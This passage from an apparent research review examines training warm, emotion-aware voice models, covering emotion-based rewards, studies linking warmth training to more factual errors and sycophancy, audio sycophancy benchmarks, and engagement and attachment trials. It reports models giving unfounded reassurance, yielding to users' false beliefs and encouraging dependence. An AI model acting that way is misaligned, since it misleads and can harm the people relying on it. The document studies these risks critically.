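All three mirror happiness, and none calls for an angry reply to an angry speaker. They differ most on sadness. Under the rubric by Yang and colleagues, the agent should be sad when the user is sad, but the example of a top-scoring reply "offers appropriate comfort". A voice that sounds close to tears and a warm, steady one could therefore both get a 5, in which case GRPO would not favor either.

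In practice, the judge may prefer the more emotional voice. Yang and colleagues note that the judge's descriptions of tone often used "calm, neutral, or flat" for their two least expressive synthesisers, and a flat reply to a sad question gets a score of 2. A deliberately calm voice could therefore lose points if the description makes it sound flat.

The human experts preferred expressive voices most strongly on the emotion prompts, where the best and worst synthesisers were 0.85 points apart, compared with about half a point overall. But that gap is an average over six emotions, so it doesn't show whether the experts wanted more expression for angry speakers as well as happy ones.

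Dindar and colleagues say more explicitly that they wanted supportive strategies "rather than simple emotion mirroring". They wrote a goal and a speaking style for each of 12 emotions. Their model, Sympatheia, is meant to match people who are happy, excited, relaxed or content, and to slow down and speak gently to someone who is tired. When someone is sad, angry, frustrated or anxious, it should validate the feeling in a voice that is calmer or warmer than the speaker's.

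Their training data shows why copying the speaker's energy isn't enough. It places each emotion on two scales from −1 to 1, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Excitement and anger have almost the same arousal, 0.90 and 0.85, but the instructions call for a lively voice for excitement and a controlled one for anger. Rewarding the model for matching the speaker's arousal would therefore push it towards shouting back at angry people.

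Dindar and colleagues' instructions for almost every emotion also require the reply to address the feeling explicitly. Raters of the finished model were told not to give a high score to a kind, polite or helpful reply unless it also acknowledged how the user felt. So a reply that solved an annoyed caller's problem without acknowledging the annoyance could not score well, even if many annoyed callers would prefer it.

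The audio reward that Wang and colleagues used for EchoChat favours the tones in their dataset, which are all comforting, calm or excited. The mismatched examples include excited or disgusted voices for unhappy users, so the reward model can learn that a cheerful voice is wrong for someone in distress. It gets much less information about whether a calm or a comforting voice would be better.

Their data is also built on the assumption that comfort works. It includes 4,000 five-turn conversations, each written to follow a planned emotional course, such as distress, then validation, then gradual stabilisation. The simulated user calms down because the plan requires it. Training on such conversations would give a model few examples of callers who become angrier when someone tries to soothe them.

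### Rewarding the user's next emotion

A developer can instead reward the effect of a reply. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* with LUSTER, a text system that helps people find trains, hotels and restaurants. Their method could work for a voice model if a simulated user could react to how a reply sounds.

The reward, which they call the emotion advantage, works as follows:

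1. LUSTER writes six possible replies to the same message.
2. A simulated user reacts to each reply with a new message and an emotion. A positive emotion scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1.
3. Software converts the six scores into advantages with the same formula as GRPO, and discards the group if they are all equal.
4. Training reinforces the replies with a positive advantage, using PPO. One of the six replies, picked at random, continues the conversation.

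A reply can therefore earn a reward without making the user happy. Suppose a furious user stays furious after five of the six replies, but the other brings them to neutral. The five replies score −1 and the other scores 0, so the five get an advantage of about −0.45 each and the other gets about +2.24.

This reward fixes a weakness of those for ParaS2S and EchoChat, which score a reply before anyone has responded to it. It also depends on whether the user feels better, which is simpler to judge than what counts as empathy. But it always favours a shift towards positive emotion, and it accounts for only the next message.

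Feng and colleagues tested the reward alone and together with a second reward for completing the user's task. The table shows results from 3,000 simulated conversations per system, with two underlying language models. Sentiment is the simulated user's average emotion on a scale from −1 to 1. Errors are cases where the reply leaves out information it should contain or adds information it shouldn't.

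| Training | Llama: tasks completed | Llama: sentiment | Llama: errors | Phi: tasks completed | Phi: sentiment | Phi: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Then emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Then task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| Then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

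The emotion reward produced the happiest simulated users with both models. It lowered the task completion rate by 5.7 percentage points with Llama but raised it slightly with Phi. Errors rose by 46% with Llama and 30% with Phi. Some of that increase probably comes from reinforcement learning in general, because the task reward also raised errors.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the emotion reward can elicit positive reactions to replies with made-up or incomplete information. The simulated user is also a rough guide to real people. It scored 52.1% on predicting emotions (macro F1, which averages scores across the emotion categories, with 100% being perfect).

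In a trial where paid participants chatted with the systems in text, the version with both rewards did best. Participants rated their mood after the conversation at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for a version without emotion modelling or reinforcement learning. They reported that 91% of conversations with the first version succeeded, compared with 88% for the second, but with just under 100 ratings per system, that gap could easily be chance. The trial also left out the version trained only on emotion, which would have been the best test of whether real people react to that version as the simulated user did.

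In the conversation logs, the combined training raised the share of conversations in which the system asked for clarification from 53% to 73%. Warm goodbyes rose from 10% to 22%, but apologies rose only from 19% to 22%. The changes weren't always helpful. When one participant said "ok cool thanks!" after getting everything they needed, the system asked what day they would like to travel.

### How this can favour false reassurance

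Looking only one message ahead makes comforting falsehoods attractive. Suppose a caller is worried about a biopsy result, and the model considers six replies. Two say that everything will be fine, three offer to find out when the result is due, and one says that nobody can know yet. The simulated caller is relieved by the first kind, neutral about the offers and upset by the honest answer. These reactions are invented, but the calculation is Feng and colleagues':

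| Reply | Number | Emotion score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure it will be fine" | 2 | +1 | +1.21 |
| Offers to find out when the result is due | 3 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Says that nobody can know yet | 1 | −1 | −1.70 |

Training would make the unfounded promise more likely and both honest replies less likely. If the result is bad, the caller will feel worse, but training wouldn't take that into account because it happens days later.

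Sometimes the user notices a mistake immediately. In one of Feng and colleagues' logs, a participant needed to arrive by 9:45 and the system offered a train that left at 10:45. The participant asked how that could work, got a confused answer and replied "you are useless". An emotion reward would discourage mistakes like this one. It would do much less to prevent mistakes that users can't check during the conversation, and people often ask for reassurance about things they can't check.

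A task reward can counteract the problem when there is a task whose completion can be checked. Feng and colleagues give +80 for completing the task, −40 for failing and −1 for each turn, then multiply the resulting estimate by 0.1 before adding it to the emotion advantage. Success therefore adds about 12 points more than failure. Lowering the chance of success by ten percentage points lowers the total by about 1.2, which would cancel the advantage of the reassuring reply in the table.

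Even this check misses some falsehoods. The network that estimates a reply's task reward takes as input the type of information in the reply, such as a departure time, but not the time itself. It therefore gives a true time and a false one the same estimate on that turn. In the biopsy case, there is no task to complete, so no task reward would counter the emotion reward.

A model can also learn false reassurance from examples. In Wang and colleagues' example of the nervous presenter, EchoChat tells the presenter that they are succeeding, not just "maybe" succeeding. It can't know this, and a few nods from the CEO are weak evidence. The presenter would probably enjoy hearing it, so an emotion reward would be unlikely to penalize it.

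### A matching voice in a car

In 2005, Clifford Nass of Stanford University and colleagues published one of the few experiments on matching a voice to a listener's mood, *Improving Automotive Safety by Pairing Driver Emotion and Car Voice Emotion*. They showed 40 people five minutes of video clips that made them either happy or upset. The participants then drove a simulator for 20 minutes while either an energetic or a subdued voice in the car made 36 remarks and asked questions, such as how they thought the car was performing.

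Drivers had fewer accidents when the car's voice matched their mood, energetic for happy drivers and subdued for upset ones. They also paid more attention to the road and talked more to the car. A mismatched voice may take more effort to listen to, leaving less attention for driving.

The result counts against using one voice for everyone, even a calm one, since happy drivers did worse with the subdued voice. It also counts against trying to cheer up upset people with a bright voice. But it doesn't settle whether to mirror an upset person's emotion or try to change it, because a subdued voice fits both approaches. Testing that would require an angry voice, or at least an agitated one, for upset drivers.

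The experiment was also small, with 20 people in matched pairings and 20 in mismatched ones. A study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect in psychology. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Safer driving is also a different outcome from feeling better or having a problem solved.

None of the three speech projects in the earlier table compared a matching voice with a calming one for the same speakers. A modern trial could make this comparison fairly cheaply. Callers with a real complaint would hear the same words in a voice that matches their energy, a calm voice, or a voice that starts near their energy and slows down. The researchers would ask callers how they felt at the end of the call and the next day, and check whether the complaint was resolved. They would need roughly 180 callers per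 voice to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two of the voices.

### Five callers

The three approaches suit different situations, and the table compares them for five invented callers.

| Caller | Mirroring | Regulating | Acknowledging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful, has just got a job | Shares the pleasure | Dampens it | Can sound distant |
| Grieving, closing a parent's account | Can sound like acting | Hurries them past the loss | A few words, then the task |
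| Angry about a late refund | Can start an argument | Helps if it isn't condescending | Shows that the complaint has registered |
| Panicking, smells gas at home | Adds to the alarm | Helps them follow instructions | Wastes time if it takes long |
| Elated and sleepless, about to invest their savings | Encourages the plan | May slow them down | Leaves the risk unaddressed |

Joy is the easy case, and all the projects handle it in much the same way. A caller who has just got a job wants someone to be pleased for them, and mirroring their joy does little harm unless the model has misheard.

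For the grieving caller, both the rubric that requires sadness and the reward for a better mood can go wrong. A machine that sounds heartbroken about a stranger's parent may come across as false. The mood reward depends on positive emotion, which an honest reply can seldom produce in a bereaved person in one turn. If all six replies leave the caller sad, the model learns nothing from the group. If one of them gets a polite "thank you", the simulated user may count as satisfied, and training will reinforce whatever that reply said.

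The case for calming a speaker is clearest when the speaker is angry. Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman combined 154 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Anger Management Activities That Increase or Decrease Arousal* (2024). Activities that lower arousal, such as slow breathing and meditation, reduced anger, while those that raise it, such as jogging, had almost no effect on average. The studies tested things that angry people did themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model's voice affects a caller. They suggest that matching a caller's agitation is unlikely to help the caller let it out. EchoChat's approach of taking the caller's side in words while using a calmer voice seems a sensible default, as long as the caller also gets the refund.

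Panic calls for the strongest regulation. Someone who smells gas needs a slow, steady voice and short instructions to leave the house and call the emergency line. The voice should be calm, but the words should make the danger clear, because "don't worry" could keep the caller indoors. The model also shouldn't ask them to explore their feelings. EchoChat's training offers little preparation for the most serious calls, because Wang and colleagues removed examples that implied self-harm or credible threats. That is an understandable precaution with synthetic data, but a developer would have to handle those calls in some other way.

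An elated caller is the hardest case for current training. Suppose someone phones at three in the morning, talking fast, and says they haven't slept for days, have never felt better, and are about to put their savings into an invention that will end hunger. Little need for sleep, rapid speech and grand plans are signs of mania, though a model can't diagnose it from a phone call. Sympatheia's instructions are to match an excited user's energy and celebrate with them. Yang and colleagues' rubric gives a 5 for sharing a happy user's joy, and Feng and colleagues' reward gives +1 if the caller stays happy. All three would favour celebrating with this caller.

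This caller may sound just like the person who got the job. Only their words distinguish the two, and much of the training for voice models tries to stop the models from relying on words. ParaS2SBench's neutrality filter makes sense for testing whether a model uses the voice, but a model trained only on sentences that pass the filter gets no practice in giving the words more weight than a happy voice.

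### Making the reward depend on the case

A developer could replace the reward for positive emotion with a reward for moving the caller towards a state that suits the situation. Using the valence and arousal scales, the reward would be:

reward = distance from target before the reply − distance from target after it

For the panicking caller, the target might be a valence of −0.2 and an arousal of 0.1, which would leave the caller worried but able to act. For the elated caller, it might be 0.5 and 0.2, which would leave them cheerful but less agitated. For the grieving caller, the developer could turn off this part of the reward and score only whether the reply was kind and useful. The table compares this approach with a reward for positive emotion. The starting points are Sympatheia's coordinates for anxiety, excitement and sadness, while the targets and later moods are invented.

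| Caller | Reply | Valence and arousal before | Valence and arousal after | Reward for positive emotion | Reward with a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panicking | Steady instructions | −0.40, 0.65 | −0.30, 0.30 | −1 | +0.36 |
| Grieving | Brisk cheering-up | −0.75, −0.65 | 0.10, 0.00 | +1 | Off |
| Grieving | A few words of sympathy | −0.75, −0.65 | −0.75, −0.65 | −1 | Off |
| Elated | Celebration | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.75, 0.90 | +1 | 0 |
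| Elated | Friendly, slower voice | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.40 | +1 | +0.54 |

The reward for positive emotion gives −1 to the reply that helped the panicking caller, because the caller is still frightened. It gives both replies to the elated caller the same score, because both leave the caller happy. The target reward ranks these replies more sensibly.

It still doesn't prevent false reassurance. Telling the person who smells gas that there is no danger might calm them faster than the instructions would. A developer would need to check separately that the reply is true and safe. It would be better to make passing this check a condition for any reward than to add it as another score, because a large enough improvement in mood could outweigh a dangerous falsehood if the scores were added together.

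Someone also has to choose the target, and the model has to recognise which case it is in. For the elated caller, it may be simpler to consider the decision than the person's mental state. The reward could stop favouring enthusiasm whenever a caller is about to do something expensive and hard to undo, whatever their mood. The model wouldn't need to guess whether someone is ill, and the rule would also protect a healthy person carried away by a bad investment. This leaves open whether it is acceptable to steer people's moods without telling them.

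Mistakes about the speaker's emotion also do more harm when the model's approach depends on that emotion. Dindar and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the emotion coordinates they gave Sympatheia. An automatic judge scored its replies 4.32 out of 5 with exact coordinates, 3.79 when the errors had a standard deviation of only 0.1, and 3.30 when it was 0.5. When a model is unsure whether a caller is angry or frightened and there is no emergency, briefly asking what is wrong is better than confidently trying to soothe them, because the answer can correct the model's guess.

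## Whether training for warmth costs accuracy

Rewarding a model based on the user's mood can encourage false reassurance, but a warm style might make a model less accurate even without a reward for pleasing the user. The best evidence comes from text models. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five of these models to sound warmer and counted their mistakes.

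### What the Oxford study found

The Oxford Internet Institute team took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies to be warmer, with more empathy, validation and informal language, while preserving the exact meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer than the originals.

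The original and warm versions of each model answered questions with checkable answers from four datasets covering general trivia, common falsehoods, disinformation such as conspiracy theories, and medicine. They responded in free text, which GPT-4o marked. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that controls for model and task.

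The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes how two models answered when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm model called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified documents supported the idea.

The team also added a sentence to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or a wrong answer the user claimed to believe. The table gives the gap between the warm and original models in each case.

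| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much the answer matters | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness accounts for most of the effect of emotion, since anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a false belief, warm models made 11 points more errors than the original models. Not all of that gap is sycophancy, because warm models made about 7 points more errors even when users didn't state a false belief. Stating one widened the gap by about 4 points.

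Some descriptions of the study make the effect sound larger than the four task averages, which are all below 10 points. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models in the harder conditions, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". The baseline for sadness also changed between versions. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), compared the 11.9 points with 6.8, the plain average of the four tasks, and reported that the gap nearly doubled. The published paper compares them with 7.43 and gives an increase of 60%.

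### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations.

Warm models did about as well as the originals on general benchmarks of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often, though that result may not generalize. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, applied a similar warm rewrite to four smaller models and found that it made some of them easier to talk into harmful answers.

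Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers tend to contain more errors. Adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative control was cold fine-tuning, in which the team trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise, neutral style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The evidence from GPT-4o is weaker because the team had to use a lower learning rate for its cold version, which may have changed the model less.

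Finally, the team instructed the original models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy fell again, but by less and not as consistently. When the questions included false beliefs, the drop reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

### A replication that blames the training data

Cold replies differ from warm ones in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. A cleaner comparison would train a model on the same conversations with their original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, did this. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions: the original replies, a warm rewrite, and a rewrite whose tone depended on the topic. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table gives the average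 change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points:

| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrite | Tone varied by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medicine | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| Mathematics | −13.3 | −8.0 | −6.0 |

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones, and more in mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not warmth.

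This is a serious objection to the Oxford result for small models. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't run the cold control on Llama-8b or Mistral-Small, their two smallest models, so some of those models' errors may come from fine-tuning in general. The objection is weaker for the larger models, where cold training on the same conversations did little or no harm. The training also seems to have been more damaging in the replication, where warm models lost 8 points in mathematics, while the Oxford ones lost almost nothing. Running the control with original replies on Llama-70b and GPT-4o would show which account is right for models of that size.

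The replication also could not have detected much extra sycophancy. Before any training, the three models resisted the user's opinion only 4% to 6% of the time on its sycophancy test, so they could hardly get worse.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Training on a warm version of this data kept scores on trivia, falsehoods and medicine within three points of the starting models' scores. But scores for honesty under pressure, which measure how often a model stands by what it otherwise says is true, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone depended on the topic, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. So the warm models kept their knowledge but stuck to it less often under pressure, which is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues describe. The honesty test has only 125 questions, but all three models did worse with the warm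 data than with the varied data.

### Why warmth might cause errors

People often soften a difficult truth to protect a relationship, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this habit from people. Warmth and agreement tend to occur together in training text, so making a model warmer would then also make it more agreeable. The results for warm instructions support this explanation. The instructions added no training data, so the link between warmth and errors must already have been in the models. The effect of sadness also fits, since general damage from fine-tuning would have little reason to get worse when a user is sad.

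Raters could strengthen a model's tendency to side with users by rewarding agreement. Stanford (2026) reports research in which chatbots giving advice on personal matters affirmed users' behaviour far more than people did. Users became more convinced they were right, and they preferred the agreeable models.

The errors could also come from the rewriting. If GPT-4o sometimes dropped a correction or a caveat to make a reply friendlier, the models would have learned to do the same. The Oxford team compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set, or some 220 replies, could be unfaithful. But flawed rewrites can't explain why instructions to be warm caused errors on their own.

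Better data may prevent much of the loss in accuracy. Shi and colleagues first tested instructions, and found that telling GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply lowered its trivia score from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts gave the best trivia score of all the instructions they tried. Their training data with varied tone used a warm style for only 17% of examples, all on emotional support. It used a professional tone for medicine and safety, and a firm one where a user might expect agreement. The approach had drawbacks, including an 11-point drop in programming for the Llama model, which still agreed with users more than 90% of the time.

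Cheung and Yang tried a different approach and tested it on refusals rather than factual accuracy. They rewrote the user's side of the training conversations to be blunter and less agreeable, and paired it with warm replies meant to defuse tension. The resulting models stayed warm and gave fewer harmful answers than models with ordinary warmth training. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something similar for accuracy, using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. A developer could also use a reward that scores warmth and accuracy together.

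Shi and colleagues ran the experiment most similar to voice model training, but it is also the least developed, with a single run on one 7-billion-parameter text model. They used reinforcement learning with a reward centred on empathy. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. Yang and colleagues' reward covers more than empathy, but it doesn't measure factual accuracy.

### Sycophancy in audio models

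Audio models may be easier to mislead in speech than in text. *Hearing is Believing* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SYAUDIO, a benchmark of 4,319 questions about recordings, spoken arithmetic and moral scenarios. After the model answers, the user objects, asks "Are you sure?" or suggests a wrong answer. In another variant, the question assumes something false. The main score is the percentage of correct answers that the model changes.

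For arithmetic and moral questions, Yao and colleagues also varied whether the question and the misleading remark were written or spoken:

| Model | Both written | Only the remark spoken | Only the question spoken | Both spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 23.9 |
| Average | 14.1 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 41.5 |

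Speaking either part alone adds about four points to the average, but speaking both adds 27, compared with the nine or so that might be expected from adding the two effects. The two commercial models changed correct answers about six times as often in speech as in text.

This doesn't prove that a voice makes models more eager to please. Yao and colleagues suggest that models may also retain a spoken question less reliably than a written one, which would make them more likely to give way. When a model's first answer was wrong and the user supplied a correct hint, it fixed the answer 31% of the time in text and 23% in speech, so the models weren't simply more likely to change their answers in speech. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. Fine-tuning also reduced the problem in all three open models the team trained. Of the 5,000 training examples, 3,750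 taught the model to resist misleading remarks and 1,250 taught it to accept valid corrections.

The benchmark varies speaking rate and background noise but not the emotion in the voice. Slower speech led to slightly less agreement, and noise had no consistent effect. Yao and colleagues leave emotional support and how assertive a speaker sounds to future work.

### From stated sadness to heard sadness

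In the Oxford study, users wrote that they were sad. A caller may instead ask about a medicine in a shaky voice without mentioning how they feel. The extra errors will appear only if the model detects the shaky voice and responds to it as it would to a written statement of sadness.

Many audio models barely use how a speaker's voice sounds, so they might avoid the problem. Training them to respond to tone would remove that protection. In one of *ParaBridge*'s examples, a speaker laughs while reporting a fatal disaster. The untrained model discusses the facts of the disaster, while the trained one responds to the mismatch between the event and the laughter. The trained model's reply may be better, but the speaker's tone drew it away from the facts, even though the speaker never mentioned that tone.

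A speaker's voice can also change a model's behaviour in ways that were not trained. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that audio models responded differently to the same harmful requests depending on the emotion in the voice, and that moderate emotion was often riskier than strong emotion. *Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs* (2025) includes a small test in which the written question contradicted the emotion in the recording, for instance by calling an unhappy speaker happy. The model's answer followed the recording in 17 of 27 cases.

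Hearing distress might also cause a different kind of error. When Shi and colleagues wrapped factual questions in emotional sentences, a Llama model they had not trained fell from 43% to 29% accuracy on medical reasoning. Sometimes it gave out crisis-support contacts instead of answering. A voice model that treated every shaky voice as an emergency would be just as unhelpful to a caller with a medical question. The researchers' warm model, trained on data resembling the tests, lost only 4 points, so warm training doesn't always make a model more sensitive to emotion.

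Yang and colleagues' VoiceBench scores measure general ability, not accuracy with a distressed speaker, so they don't settle whether training for warmth reduces accuracy. The warm models in the Oxford study kept most of their scores on general benchmarks but made more errors on other questions.

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment would start from one speech-to-speech model and train three versions on the same prompts:

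- one learns to reply in a plain tone, as a control;
- one learns to suit its words and voice to the speaker, as Yang and colleagues' model does;
- one learns only a warmer delivery, from pairs of recordings with identical words, like those that Arora and colleagues used for emotion.

Actors would record the same factual questions, word for word, in a neutral voice and a sad one. Some recordings would include a false belief. In a further set, the actors would say in a neutral voice that they feel sad, repeating the Oxford condition in speech. A judge would mark the answers from transcripts so that a pleasant voice couldn't influence the marks.

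Suppose, to use invented figures, that the plain version gets 20% of questions wrong when they are asked in a neutral voice and 22% when they are asked in a sad one, perhaps because sad speech is harder to make out. If the version trained to suit the speaker gets 23% and 31% wrong, its errors rise by 8 points instead of 2. The extra 6 points are the accuracy lost by training the model to respond to unstated sadness. The same subtraction would work with real figures.

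If the difference were near zero, the researchers would need to check that the model had detected the sadness. They could play it other sentences in the same voices, such as the one about the new mall, and see whether its replies changed.

In the Oxford study, sadness widened the accuracy gap by about 4.5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 2,900 questions per condition, assuming that about a quarter of answers are wrong and that answers are independent. Because every version would answer the same questions, the number needed might be half that, so the Oxford study's 1,625 questions could be just enough.

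The third version tests an option that text models don't have, which is to correct someone plainly but in a kind voice. Training the delivery may still affect the words, since the same parameters produce both. If the third version made no more errors than the plain one, developers could train warmth into the voice and leave the wording of factual answers alone.

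## Whether rewarding empathy leads to engagement-seeking

Besides costing accuracy, warmth may keep people talking when the conversation does them no good. Engagement-seeking means behaving in ways that make people use a product more, whether or not the extra use benefits them. A developer could cause it without meaning to, and the argument for expecting it has four premises:

1. People rate warmer voices higher.
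2. Warmer voices make people talk longer or grow more attached.
3. Developers train on signals that include users' approval or how much they use the product.
4. Training on those signals favours whatever keeps people talking.

If all four are true, a developer who only wants a kinder assistant could end up with one that is hard to stop using. Each has some support, but the evidence comes from different systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, some of which used only text.

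### How long people like a warm model

The best evidence on liking comes from a text model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to five versions of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. Each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how much relationship-building behaviour they showed, such as humour, claims of having feelings and signs of interest in the user. The team set this level with a steering vector, a fixed pattern that software adds to the model's internal activations. They multiplied the vector by a number from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm).

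The table compares the warm versions (above 0) with the cold ones (below 0) on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Lead of the warm versions | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |

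People preferred the warm versions and found them 5.4 points more likeable, but not more useful. The preference also shrank over time. Engagingness ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. At those rates, the remaining lead would disappear after about 11 more sessions, or a little over two weeks of weekday use, though the trial ended too early to test this. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

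Ratings peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and fell at +1, where the model may have seemed to claim too much for a machine. This is a good reason to doubt that training on ratings would make a model warmer without limit. Such training could still make models warmer than they are now, however, because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 sat at about +0.28. Most developers could therefore still have gained approval by adding warmth, and the setting with the highest ratings also produced the most attachment.

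There is less evidence about voices. The experts in Yang and colleagues' project preferred expressive synthesisers to flat ones, but they were judging how well the voice suited the user, and a warm voice doesn't suit everyone.

### What four weeks of talking did

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant trial of voice. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or free choice. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

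The two voices used the same model with different written instructions. One prompt told ChatGPT to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions when that felt right. The other asked for a formal, efficient manner and a neutral tone whatever the user's mood. The table gives three results. Dependence is scored from 1 to 5, and the comparison adjusts for how long people used the chatbot.

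| Version | Minutes a day | Replies that showed empathy | Emotional dependence, compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | 47% | n/a |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 29% | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 43% | −0.11 |

People used the engaging voice for 1.81 more minutes a day than text, a 42% increase. Two thirds of that difference appeared with the neutral voice, so most of it came from speaking rather than from warmth. The engaging personality added 0.60 minutes, about 11% more than the neutral voice. The comparison between the two voices is more reliable than the comparisons with text, because the team had to estimate typing time with rough rules.

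Empathetic wording doesn't explain the differences in use either, since text had the most empathetic replies and the least use. The more empathetic of the two voices got more use, but its prompt also included an instruction to be captivating. The prompt changed what the model said as well as how it sounded, so the trial can't show how much a warm tone contributes to use.

The results on wellbeing are the best objection to the second premise. After controlling for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text. But if a voice makes people talk more, and talking more makes them dependent, controlling for time removes that part of the voice's effect from the comparison.

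The published figures allow a rough correction for the extra time people spent with the engaging voice. The confidence intervals imply that daily use varied between people with a standard deviation of about 2.7 minutes, so the extra 1.81 minutes is about 0.7 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of use went with 0.106 more dependence, which adds about 0.07 for the engaging voice. That cancels roughly three fifths of its 0.11 advantage and leaves a tiny benefit of about 0.04. The correction assumes that time causes dependence, which the trial can't establish because the researchers didn't assign anyone to talk for longer.

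These effects are also less certain than the paper's main analysis suggests. Its regression tables list 981 observations but nearly 4,900 degrees of freedom, so the calculation seems to have counted each person five times. In a second analysis, which accounts for repeated measurements of the same people, no difference between voice and text was statistically significant. Longer use was still associated with more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with other people.

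Dependence may have been hard to detect because the questions were extreme. One was whether people felt an "unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot was distant, and the average score after the first week was only 1.45 out of 5. Kirk and colleagues asked about milder feelings and found clearer effects. They also compared warm versions with deliberately cold ones, whereas Fang and colleagues compared their voices with ordinary ChatGPT text, which was already friendly.

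### Attachment without enjoyment

The most worrying result in the table from Kirk and colleagues is that people became sadder about their conversations ending while they enjoyed warm models less. The researchers describe this as a split between liking something and wanting it, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They classified participants by whether each feeling rose or fell, and 23% came to like the model less but want it more. For about every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When they compared a warm model and emotional topics with a cold model and political ones, it was one more for about every 11 people.

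The team also measured whether participants took extra time to say goodbye to the model at the end, and 44% did. The warm and cold groups didn't differ significantly in how often they said goodbye, partly because people who had talked to the coldest version did so quite often. Those who had used warm versions did express more interest in AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100.

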